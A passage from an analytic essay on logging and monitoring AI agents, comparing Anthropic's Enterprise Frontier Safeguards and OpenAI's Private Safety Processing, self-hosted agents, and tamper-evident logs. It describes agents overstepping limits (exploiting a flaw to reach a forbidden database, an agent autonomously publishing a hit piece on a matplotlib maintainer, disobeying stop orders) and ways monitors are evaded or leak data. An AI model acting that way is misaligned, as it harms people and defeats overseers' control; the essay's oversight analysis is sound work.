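Thieves and courts can also reach stored data. The access log would show which reviewer opened a conversation, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who got around the controls. Short retention limits how much an intruder could take. It gives less protection against a court, because a legal hold can suspend deletion. Zero data retention protected OpenAI's customers from the 2025 order, but firms that had negotiated for the same protection from Anthropic lost it under Anthropic's rule.

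Anthropic can reply that an attack on a hospital may do more damage than storing prompts for a month. That may be right for its most capable models, but it is much less persuasive for an agent handling the bookkeeper's invoices, which creates the same privacy risk and far less danger. Retention should therefore depend on what an agent can do, what it can access and which model it runs.

### Flags and false alarms

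Neither company has disclosed its specific criteria for flagging activity as unsafe. The criteria matter because a flag opens a conversation to human review and can extend its storage from 30 days to two years. Developers have a fair reason to keep the details private, since an attacker could use them to avoid being flagged. They could still publish the broad categories, the share of flags that turn out to be wrong and how long it takes to resolve a flag. They could also tell a customer about a flag once the warning would no longer help an attacker.

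Even a good scanner will flag innocent people, because attackers are rare. In the example above, the odds are 1.9 to 1 that an account with thirty suspicious requests belongs to an attacker, so about one in three such accounts is innocent. If the developer flagged accounts after only twenty requests, it would flag about thirty innocent customers for each attacker. The bookkeeper could be one of them, because after losing €4,000 she might well ask her agent how fraudsters imitate suppliers and disguise payments, as a fraudster might.

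A stricter filter can discard true alarms along with false ones. To monitor its own staff's agents, Anthropic uses a second stage that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two cases this stage also discarded most of the true alarms, according to thezvi. Human reviewers also make this mistake. When Anthropic checked the tasks it uses to train its models, it found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

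A false alarm does less harm if the developer questions a flagged customer before suspending them. A security-testing firm could show its contract with the company it is testing, and a customer whose key had been stolen would want to know at once. If a threat is urgent, the developer may have to block the customer first, but it should then offer a quick appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

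### A developer that judges its own model

When a developer scans for misbehaviour by the model, rather than for misuse, which is usually the customer's fault, it is looking for faults in its own product and may prefer not to find or publish them. If the bookkeeper's agent paid a fraudster because of a known weakness in the model, the developer would have evidence of that weakness from other customers and a reason not to disclose it.

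Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some reason to trust it. It disclosed the three break-ins although the organisations it had reached hadn't noticed them. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, after finding that it had overlooked the systems used by outside raters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But outsiders can't tell from a company's disclosures how many incidents it has left out. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could confirm that the three break-ins were the only ones, and listed this among the questions the company had failed to answer fully.

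In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic promised clear criteria for what it reports and when. That would help, though the company would still apply the criteria itself. Letting someone else read the records is a stronger remedy. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, about a review of the July incidents with access to all the transcripts.

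It would be harder to give an outsider the same access to customers' logs, because each extra reader intrudes further on the privacy of the people in them. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic tried a narrower kind of access for research with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. An examiner looking for misbehaviour could ask for the text only where the other records suggest a fault, the same rule a consultant diagnosing a single agent would follow. The examiner should choose which records to sample, since a developer could leave out embarrassing ones.

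## Customer-held logs scanned by the developer's software

Comparing requests over several weeks requires storing them, but the customer can keep the prompts and outputs in storage it controls and let the developer's software read them there. After many business customers had found Anthropic's 30-day retention rule hard to accept, OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September.

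Many customers accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but didn't want Anthropic's staff to do it. Anthropic says that regulated firms often work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and that the firms' own staff already have clearance. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes a statement for the announcement by Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at the US bank Wells Fargo, describing the arrangement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

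### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS opened as a public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes that version. If a bank runs its agents on one of Anthropic's most capable models and switches on every EFS control, a request goes through these steps:

1. The bank's harness sends a prompt, and the model answers. Anthropic's classifiers check that request by itself, as they do under plain zero data retention.
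2. The system transfers the prompt and the output to the bank's own cloud account, for instance in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage. After the transfer, Anthropic keeps no copy.
3. The bank encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access.
4. Anthropic's software reads a rolling window of the records and looks for patterns across requests. These include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended.
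5. When the software finds such a pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The bank's security team can fetch it from the bank's storage or through an API, and can feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts.
6. The team looks up the matching records in its own storage and decides what to do.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) says customers keep the data on their own servers. In practice, they rent the storage from Amazon or Google, though Anthropic charges nothing for EFS itself.

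Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a bank that chooses only the first doesn't necessarily get the others. In September, Anthropic said that EFS required no human review by its employees. Pogorelec makes a stronger claim about the beta, that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the content and that neither Anthropic nor the cloud providers use it to train models or classifiers.

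Who runs the scanner depends on where the customer buys the model. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within its systems. Microsoft's customers are still waiting for support. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Bedrock customers outside the programme for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review what a classifier flags. It doesn't share the retained text with Anthropic. Customers eligible for EFS have zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days too, unless they have moved to the new storage.

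### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system has two forms. In the first, the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, which OpenAI counts as zero data retention. In the second, OpenAI stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of those keys. In both forms, OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.

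When the software flags something, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it appeals, send OpenAI whatever content it thinks will help. OpenAI's announcement doesn't state who decides appeals, how long they take or whether the customer keeps its access in the meantime. If a firm relies on an agent every day, waiting three weeks for a correct decision might harm it nearly as much as a wrong decision would.

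By November, OpenAI's developer documentation listed the first form as "ZDR with Private Safety Processing". Customers have to set up their own storage and meet the technical requirements in a separate OpenAI guide. The usual limits of zero data retention still apply, so customers have to store their agent's state themselves, as Codex does.

OpenAI also sets out three cases in which it may keep content:

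- **Private Retention**, formerly called Eyes Off. OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, after notifying the customer in writing. It then keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No person reviews them unless the law requires it.
- **Safety Retention.** If it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent activity that poses a severe risk, OpenAI can keep the content that its classifiers flag for a particular customer, and its staff can read it. This also requires written notice in advance.
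- **Suspected child sexual abuse images.** OpenAI keeps these for manual review under every arrangement, because US law requires it to report such material.

These clauses make the promise of zero data retention less firm than it appeared in August. OpenAI can apply Private Retention to a customer it doesn't suspect of anything, just by giving notice, so it could use it to do much of what Anthropic did in June, one customer at a time. The exception for legally required review is hard to reconcile with keys that only the customer holds. It suggests either that OpenAI has some way to decrypt these logs or that it expects the customer to do so on request. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for further details, and a customer should check there, before signing, who can decrypt the logs.

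### The arrangements compared

| | Ordinary retention | Plain ZDR | EFS, with every option on | PSP, with customer storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storage | Developer, usually for up to 30 days | No lasting copy at the developer, with exceptions | Customer's cloud account | Customer's infrastructure |
| Encryption keys | Developer, by default | No stored text to encrypt | Customer | Customer |
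| Software that reads the text | Developer's, within and across requests | Developer's, one request at a time | Anthropic's or the cloud provider's, across requests | OpenAI's, across requests |
| Recipient of alerts | Developer | Developer | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Human review | Developer's approved reviewers | Normally none | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI's if the customer shares content |
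| Power to cut off service | Developer | Developer | Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI |

The last row hardly changes. A customer who holds the records can use them as evidence in a dispute with the developer, but the developer can still end the service.

### When a thief uses the customer's key

When a thief uses the bank's stolen API key from his own computer, the bank's harness does not record his prompts, and under plain zero data retention the developer does not keep them either. Under EFS, the prompts reach Anthropic through the bank's account, so they should be stored with the account's other prompts in the bank's storage, where the scanner looks for signs of stolen credentials. The scanner then alerts the bank, which has a strong incentive to act and can cancel the key immediately.

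The bank can also compare the records in storage with its harnesses' own logs of the prompts they sent, which a developer can't easily do. A stored prompt that isn't in the harness logs must have come from somewhere else, so this check would catch a thief even if their requests looked innocent.

The bank's custody of the logs becomes a weakness if the thief has stolen more than the API key. Pogorelec cites an attack on about 50 organisations in which an agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If those credentials included an administrator's password for the bank's cloud account, the attacker could delete both the prompts and the Safety Cases. The bank should keep the logs in a separate account, with settings that stop anyone from deleting them for at least a month.

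A thief with keys from several firms is harder to catch, because the requests may look like an attack only when viewed together across all the accounts used. Both companies stress the need to compare activity across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether the software may compare different customers' records. If it can't, losing that comparison is the biggest drawback relative to ordinary retention. The developer might still connect the requests in other ways, such as by the network address they came from.

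A developer that relies on customers to store logs should require a minimum storage period, because the scanner would lose older evidence if a customer deleted its logs sooner.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose an employee asks an agent to update a report. The agent doesn't have permission to read one of the databases it needs, so it exploits a software flaw to get in. Pogorelec gives this kind of break-in as an example of what EFS should detect. The scanner can read the request, the agent's tool calls and the results, because all of these pass through the model. The bank's staff can then find the records, close the flaw and check what the agent read.

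The scanner can check only what reaches the model. If the agent wrote a small program and left it running, any damage the program did later might not appear in a prompt. The prompts also may not show what the agent was allowed to do, since the employee's manager could have approved the access by phone. That could cause a false alarm, which the bank can clear up much faster than Anthropic could.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer rather than removing it, and that PSP detects misuse but doesn't give the customer a forensic record. A large bank has people who can reconstruct an incident from tool calls, but a firm with no security team may need an outside consultant to interpret an alert.

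The bookkeeper's €4,000 payment would probably have raised no alert even if she had used EFS. Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse, and paying an invoice from a familiar supplier is what her agent is supposed to do. But a customer that holds its own logs can run a second scanner for harms that the developer has no reason to care about, for example by comparing each new account number with the one on the supplier's last invoice.

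### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Both systems work badly if the person who gets the alert is the person it is about. If a company sells fake investments and uses agents to write to its victims, a Safety Case would reveal to the fraudsters that the scanner had flagged them, and perhaps roughly why. They could then change their methods and delete the records.

Screening customers makes this less likely. Organisations have to apply for EFS, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic designed the system with large banks and other established firms, where the wrongdoer is more likely to be one employee than the whole company. In that case, alerting the customer works well, as long as the alert goes to a security team that the employee doesn't belong to and can't influence.

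OpenAI's design is better when the customer is dishonest, because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can suspend the account without the customer's help. Anthropic's EFS announcement mentions only the customer as a recipient of the new alerts. Anthropic should get at least a minimal alert too. Otherwise, a company could ignore ten serious warnings and remain a customer in good standing.

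A category and a severity level are weak grounds for cutting anyone off, though, because a paid security tester can trigger the same signal as an attacker. An appeal should distinguish the two, but the customer chooses what to send, and a fraudster would send only harmless conversations. To address this, the system could compute a hash of each record when storing it, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The developer could keep only the list of hashes, which wouldn't reveal the conversations. On appeal, the developer could use the list to check whether the customer had left out or edited anything from the period in question.

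Under OpenAI's Safety Retention, OpenAI staff can read flagged content when the risk is severe. The written notice is fair to honest customers, but it also warns dishonest ones, who would presumably stop using the model. That would protect future victims but wouldn't help past victims, who need the records those customers hold. AWS is blunter with Bedrock customers, emailing them to ask about suspected violations, and may suspend those that don't answer.

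A reasonable contract would combine parts of these. It would require the customer to keep the flagged records for a fixed period and reply to a serious alert within a few days, and would let the developer suspend the service if the customer didn't comply. A customer that ignored an alert would then have a dated record of the warning in its own storage, which a victim's lawyer might request if a court has the power to order its release.

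### What the developer can learn about its model

Developers also use logs to find faults in their models. Under PSP, OpenAI can still count flags. If it saw 12 flags for disobeying an order to stop in a million tasks with one version of a model, and 30 in a million with the next, chance would not usually explain the rise. OpenAI would have reason to investigate and perhaps to return customers to the older version.

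OpenAI couldn't determine the cause from the count alone. The new version might be less obedient, but customers might also have started giving it longer tasks, or OpenAI might have updated the scanner between the two counts. To find out, its engineers could try to reproduce the fault in their own tests, look for it in the traffic of customers with ordinary retention, or ask an affected customer to share an example. The first two would often be enough, because consumer accounts alone produce a huge number of conversations. They would work less well for a fault that appears only in, say, a bank's internal software.

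Customers could help without sharing any text by reporting whether each alert was real. The developer would then learn how often the scanner's alerts are wrong, which it can't work out from the alerts alone. Some customers would mark embarrassing incidents as false alarms, so the figures would need occasional checks. Customers might also agree to write a fictional version of a real incident with the same structure, much as programmers share a short piece of code that reproduces a bug.

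Alerts of this kind also make it harder for a developer to overlook a fault in its own model. When customers have the records and the alerts, two banks that suspect the same fault can compare their evidence. But the developer still writes the scanner, and could set it to ignore behaviour that would reflect badly on the model. A second scanner under the customer's control would help guard against that too.

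### What "staff cannot see it" leaves out

Both systems let the developer's software read the records, since it couldn't scan them otherwise. MindStudio, a software company's blog, argues that EFS is closer to "zero data custody, with Anthropic keeping a standing read permission". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes the related complaint that it is unclear how the companies' software reads data the companies say they can't see.

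The developer's software can scan customer-held logs partly because the customer gives it access. In Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS*, a general guide to customer-managed keys, the customer creates a key in Amazon's key service and then gives Anthropic access to it. The customer can later withdraw that access, which would make the stored records unreadable to Anthropic. Until then, having the key doesn't prevent Anthropic's systems from reading the records.

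The difference matters because the company could change a scanner that looks for attacks on hospitals into one that looks for leaked trade secrets or criticism of a government. A promise about human access doesn't rule that out, since no employee would have to open a conversation. The customer also has to trust that nothing else on the company's servers kept a copy of the prompt when the model processed it.

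Limiting what the scanner can send out gives better protection. Suppose an alert to the developer can have one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels. That makes 64 possible alerts, so each can carry at most six bits of information. A scanner rigged to leak secrets would need about 1,000 alerts to send 750 characters, roughly a long paragraph, plus a little more through their timing, and a customer would notice that many alerts. This works only if the customer can verify that the scanner has no other way to send data out, and if the developer cannot secretly add categories that reveal confidential information, such as a planned merger.

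Without an independent audit, customers mostly have to trust the companies' claims about the scanning. The companies' announcements include no figures for how many attacks the systems catch or how many innocent customers they flag. An auditor could measure both by planting realistic attacks and ordinary security work among a customer's records. The auditor should also test what happens after an alert, because a scanner is of little use if nobody reads its reports.

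### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Technical methods could replace some of this trust. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor, where the hardware encrypts its memory so that even the people who operate the machine can't read it. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there. Applied to a scanner, they could work like this:

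1. The developer gives the scanning program to an auditor, who examines it and computes its hash.
2. A server loads the program into the protected part of its processor.
3. The processor measures the program it has loaded and signs a statement containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The customer's key service checks the signature and the hash. If they match the version that the customer has approved, it releases the key for the records.
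5. The program reads the records, and sends out an alert if it finds something.

If the developer changed the program, its hash would change and the key service would not release the key. The customer would therefore know that only the approved program could decrypt its records, which is a much stronger guarantee than a promise that no employee will look at them.

Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit those guarantees. Tetali describes the field as still open. Neither company's original announcement mentioned attestation, so customers shouldn't assume they are getting these guarantees.

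Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the scanner catches attacks or that the categories it reports are fair. The hash has to cover the classifier and its rules, because a hash of only a small program that downloads its instructions from the developer proves very little. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from this kind of hardware.

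The servers that run the model are a larger gap, because they process the prompt before the record reaches the customer's storage. Attesting the scanner alone doesn't show whether those servers keep a copy. To prove that they don't, the developer would have to run the model under the same protection, which is harder and more expensive because a large model runs on many chips at once.

Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Attackers constantly change their methods, so a developer may want to update its scanner every week, and every update produces a new hash. Few customers could examine new versions that often. An auditor could approve updates for all of them, under a duty to keep the detection rules secret from attackers. Urgent updates could take effect at once if the auditor checked them within a few days and the customer could see that a provisional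 version was running. This would weaken the guarantee a little, but using a scanner that is always a month out of date would be worse.

### Consumers and small firms

Consumers can't use either system. PSP is for eligible business and API customers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. Anthropic offers EFS only to organisations. The bookkeeper could apply as a business, but she has no security team or cloud account, and a developer has no obvious reason to prioritise her over a bank.

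The restriction has some good reasons behind it. A developer knows much less about someone who signed up with an email address than about a bank, so it can't tell whether an alert would go to a victim or a fraudster. Most people also don't want to maintain a storage account. But these reasons apply mainly to customer-held storage and to alerts that only the customer receives. OpenAI's other form of PSP, in which it stores encrypted records that its staff can't read, would need no cloud account. The bookkeeper's phone could hold the key, and OpenAI could still get the category and severity of each flag. If she lost the phone, she might lose her records unless she had a spare key.

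Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has as much reason as a bank to want to keep strangers from reading their logs, but at present only the bank can negotiate for that protection.

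## Agents run entirely by their owners

The bookkeeper can't negotiate the arrangement a bank gets, but she can run an agent herself without anyone's permission. She already has the harness on her laptop, and she could replace the hosted model with one she downloads. The developer would then have no copy of her prompts to retain, scan or give to a court.

### What the developer still receives

Companies use "self-hosted" for arrangements that differ a lot in what reaches the developer. In the most limited kind, only the agent's tools run on the customer's infrastructure. For example, *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that since May 2026, customers of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on their behalf, have been able to supply their own sandboxes. These are the isolated environments where an agent runs commands and edits files.

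Anthropic promises in *New in Claude Managed Agents* that files and repositories stay with the customer. This is true of files the agent never opens, but the harness runs on Anthropic's servers, so when the agent reads a contract, the customer's software has to send the text there as the result of the tool call. Anthropic stores the session until the customer deletes it. According to Anthropic's *Reference*, the service isn't eligible for zero data retention, even with the customer's own sandbox. Claude Code has a similar option, and Anthropic receives the session content even if the customer has Amazon or Google run the model.

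An owner who also runs the harness keeps the session history, as the bookkeeper does with OpenClaw. On 12 November 2026 Anthropic began a private beta of self-hosted Managed Agents, which gives organisations a supported way to do this. According to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), the customer runs the harness and the sandboxes and stores the credentials and session history. The customer also chooses whether to send model requests to Anthropic or to a cloud provider.

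"Entirely" slightly overstates the owners' control, because the prompts and everything the agent reads still leave their perimeter. *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) reports that if Anthropic hosts the model, each request also carries IDs for the session, the agent and the environment. The IDs contain no names or content, and the customer can't switch them off. Anthropic can use them to attribute usage. IDs like these could also show which requests belong together, which matters to a developer looking for patterns across requests.

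A customer's existing zero data retention agreement covers these requests, so an organisation can have zero data retention for this kind of agent if it runs the harness itself, but not if Anthropic runs the harness.

If the owner also runs the model, the developer receives no data from the agent. It doesn't learn that the agent exists, and it can't scan the prompts, warn the owner about a fault or suspend the account.

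| What the owner runs | Who keeps the session history | What reaches the developer | What doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools only | Developer | Messages, tool calls and their results | Files the agent never opens |
| Tools and harness | Owner | Prompts and outputs, including tool results and any memory in the prompt | Memory the harness doesn't load; actions that never pass through the model |
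| Tools, harness and model | Owner | Nothing | Everything |

### What the owner takes over

An owner who holds all the records also has to protect them. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that many people had exposed their OpenClaw control page to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that outsiders could use a badly configured page to read every password and key the agent had. They could then impersonate the owner, insert messages into conversations and take data out disguised as normal traffic. After such a break-in, the history on the owner's disk may contain instructions the owner never gave.

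Owners also have to delete old data themselves. The self-hosted Managed Agents server never deletes a session just because it is old, as Vonk notes, so an organisation that sets no deletion policy keeps everything. The baker could be worse off with such an owner than with a developer that deletes most prompts after 30 days.

Some owners decide running their own agents isn't worth the work. The company Every used to run dozens of OpenClaw agents on rented machines, and its engineers spent much of their time on crashes and expired logins. It has since moved to Anthropic's hosted service, according to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026).

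### The article about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the popular charting library matplotlib, closed a code change proposed by crabby-rathbun, an account belonging to an AI agent. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent, which ran on OpenClaw, responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words and contained obvious factual errors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

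Shambaugh wanted to know whether a person had told the agent to do it. The records that could show this were on the machine of someone he couldn't identify. Any company that hosted a model for the agent had received prompts. Shambaugh had only what the agent had published and what was public on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code.

Following a reader's instructions, Shambaugh collected the account's activity and described the results on The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody had ordered the article, because typing an order takes a few seconds. Shambaugh asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary, and asked above all for the history of the agent's "soul" document, a text file that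 sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can edit.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. They had meant the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, as a kind of social experiment. It ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. They said they mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had neither ordered the article nor read it before the agent published it. They didn't explain why they left the agent running afterwards.

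They also shared the soul document, which instructs the agent not to back down and to champion free speech, but also not to be an asshole. The operator didn't know when the first two instructions were added, or whether the agent had written them. Dated copies would have shown when each line appeared, and an edit log would have shown who added it.

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the article while pretending to be an AI. He gives reasons for each estimate and admits that the operator's account, including the soul document, could be invented. He also argues that the answer matters less than people think, because easy harassment is a problem whether or not a person orders it. That may be right for policy, but a court deciding what the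 operator owes him would care whether the operator was malicious or careless.

A developer's log might have settled the question. If a hosted model wrote the article, the company running the model received the prompt, probably with the soul document and the recent conversation. To get that prompt, Shambaugh would have had to identify the company and probably obtain a court order before the company deleted its copy. If the model ran on the operator's own hardware, no company would have had a copy.

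### Substitutes for a developer's log

Research on this problem predates OpenClaw. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three ways to learn where agents are operating and what they do: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Chan and colleagues wanted monitoring and logs to cover agents' interactions with each other and with outside tools, as well as delayed or widespread effects. They considered versions of each measure that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are.

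Later work mostly supports this programme and reports slow progress. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers can build agents to record their own activity in a level of detail that is hard to get from human agents. It adds that visibility is still limited, partly because agents act too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary monitoring. For example, the machine running the agent that called itself MJ Rathbun could have recorded every step, but the public still has only the GitHub activity.

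| Substitute | What it can show | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner's own monitoring | Each instruction, tool call and result | That the owner hasn't edited or left out anything |
| Logs of the services the agent uses | What it did there, and when | Who told it to, or what it did elsewhere |
| Agent identifier | That an agent acted, and which one | Why it acted |
| Tamper-evident log | That nobody has changed an entry since a given time | That the entry was true, or that the log is complete |
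| Transcripts shared with researchers | How agents behave for owners who take part | How they behave for everyone else |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* that Managed Agents logs every step and that customers can send the log to the software that collects their other security records. The event list in Anthropic's *Reference* includes each tool call and whether the permission settings allowed it. It marks when the model is reasoning but leaves out the reasoning itself. When Anthropic's classifier refuses a request, a different Claude model may answer it by default, and Vonk found that only the session history shows the switch.

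None of this works unless someone reads the log. MJ Rathbun's operator had the agent write a blog so that they could follow its work, but they didn't read the article before it was published. Limits on where an agent can connect wouldn't have helped either. Pogorelec reports Anthropic's suggestion that an agent fixing broken software might be allowed to reach only the site that hosts the code and the one that supplies its components. MJ Rathbun did everything through GitHub, including publishing its blog, so a list that permitted its proper work would also have permitted the attack. Requiring a person to approve anything the agent publishes would have been more useful.

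**Logs held by services.** GitHub's records were the best evidence Shambaugh had, because the operator couldn't rewrite them. He asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that the records would remain public. The bookkeeper's bank could likewise provide evidence for the printer who never received his €4,000. But each service records only the part of an agent's activity that involves that service, and a bank's record looks the same whether the agent misread an email or the bookkeeper told it to pay the wrong account.

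An agent identifier can accompany anything the agent does, including making a payment or deleting a file. Developers can already watermark a model's text or images, but a watermark doesn't cover those actions. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards for identifiers that show people when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable.

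A limited form of agent identity checking exists inside companies. Anthropic's *Verify session identity in self-hosted environments* describes a token carried by each Claude Code session, which other services on the customer's network can check before accepting a request. This works because one organisation runs both the sessions and the services. Two parties on the internet who didn't know each other would need a token issuer they both trusted.

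An identifier that named only the developer would have done little for Shambaugh, because he already knew he was dealing with an OpenClaw agent but didn't know who was responsible for it. He has since called for rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this. A public identifier would reduce privacy, since every website could use it to link an agent's activities and learn a lot about its owner. A better design would give each site a different identifier and leave the owner's name with the issuer, which would disclose it only after a serious complaint. Someone acting in bad faith could still run an agent with no identifier, so sites would have to decide what unidentified agents may do.

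**Tamper-evident logs.** An owner can make a log that outsiders can check for changes without reading it. For each entry, the software computes

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ entryᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

where H is a hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and rᵢ is a random number that stops anyone from guessing a short entry by trying likely texts. Each h depends on all the entries before it. The owner regularly sends the latest h to somebody independent, who learns nothing about the contents. If the owner later changes an old entry, every h after it changes too, and the log no longer matches what the outsider holds.

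If MJ Rathbun's harness had done this every hour, the value deposited in the eighth hour would have fixed the contents of the log, including the operator's messages, as they stood just before or after the article appeared. The operator could then have released the log, and Shambaugh could have checked whether they had since removed an order to attack him. The deposits would also have protected an honest operator, who now has no way to prove their account.

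The method doesn't reveal orders that never entered the log. If the operator edits the soul document by hand, for example, the log won't show it unless the harness also records changes to that file. Comparing the log with GitHub's records would expose some gaps, such as comments that appear on GitHub but not in the log. The owner can still refuse to show the log to anyone, though a judge could draw conclusions from the refusal.

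A tamper-evident log can still allow deletion. If the baker has a right to erasure, the bookkeeper can destroy an entry's text and random number but keep cᵢ. The remaining entries can still be verified, and anyone can see that she removed something and where.

Owners could also donate transcripts to researchers, as 80 ChatGPT users did for the study of automatic memories. *The Role of Governments* notes that researchers have protected privacy by studying agents on test tasks instead of real ones, but suggests that technical methods may allow monitoring of real use.

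Finding rare faults this way would take a lot of donors. Anthropic found its models attacking real organisations in about one in 23,500 test runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that rare, researchers would need about 70,000 transcripts, which is a year's work from about 235 owners whose agents each do 300 tasks a year. A well-organised project could collect that many, but careless and dishonest owners are the least likely to take part. The transcripts would also include emails from people like the baker, so researchers should see the text only where they need it.

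### Moving the whole agent

An owner who controls the harness can move more than a memory file. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, published by Zhao and Zhao in September 2026, proposes that an agent should remain the same agent when its owner replaces the model, the harness, the computer and the chat app. They define what has to persist as

P = (I, M, B)

where I is the agent's identity (its name, relationships and values), M is its memory and unfinished work, and B is its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. During a move, I and B must stay the same unless the owner separately approves a change, and M may grow but not silently reset.

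The main difficulty is that copying an agent leaves two of them. If the bookkeeper copied hers to a new server and left the old one running, both might pay the same invoice. Their protocol prevents this in six stages:

1. The old agent stops taking new work, and the software marks it as no longer authorised to act.
2. The software saves the identity, memory, code version and unfinished tasks.
3. It checks that the saved copy is intact and that the new system can support it.
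4. It connects the new model, accounts and passwords.
5. It loads the saved state into a fresh session.
6. It runs further checks, authorises the new agent and resumes the tasks.

They tested this with their own software, Enoch. One agent that already had memories moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex to Claude Code, then from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity, memory, code and the IDs of 22 past tasks. In a separate, supervised test, an agent started a sum on one system, continued it on another and returned to the first. All five attempts worked the first time, as did five comparison runs without a move. In another run, the researchers killed the program halfway through, and the agent recovered and finished the task exactly once.

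The tasks were simple arithmetic, and an operator had to relay messages between the systems. The study therefore shows that the state can survive a move, but gives little evidence about whether an agent would behave the same way with a different model. The protection against duplicates also depends on cooperation. A thief's copy with working passwords would ignore it, and only the services could stop that copy, by cancelling the passwords.

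Zhao and Zhao warn that moving an agent to a new harness can put it into "a less capable security boundary". If the bookkeeper's old harness required her approval for any payment over €500 and the new one did not, the same agent with the same memory would be more dangerous after the move. They want the owner to preserve or deliberately revise the agent's permissions, password handling, logging and approval rules. They also want the agent to stop if a safeguard is missing, and to need fresh authorisation before using a new ability.

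Logging is the easiest of these to lose, because an agent works just as well without its old log. Enoch treats logs as a separate class of data, which may have its own retention policy, and moves only the logs the owner selects. That is sensible for privacy, but the owner should keep the old log where it was for as long as someone might dispute what the agent did. After several moves, no developer or cloud provider will have more than a fragment of the record. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored information that authorised them. Once an agent has moved, only its owner can keep those links intact.

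### Whether retention rules push people to unmonitored models

Downloadable models give critics of retention rules a strong argument. If a developer insists on keeping logs, people who object can run a model that no developer monitors. Attackers have the most reason to switch, which leaves the developer storing innocent customers' prompts. Shambaugh argues more generally that large companies' safety rules for their own models do nothing about models on people's personal computers.

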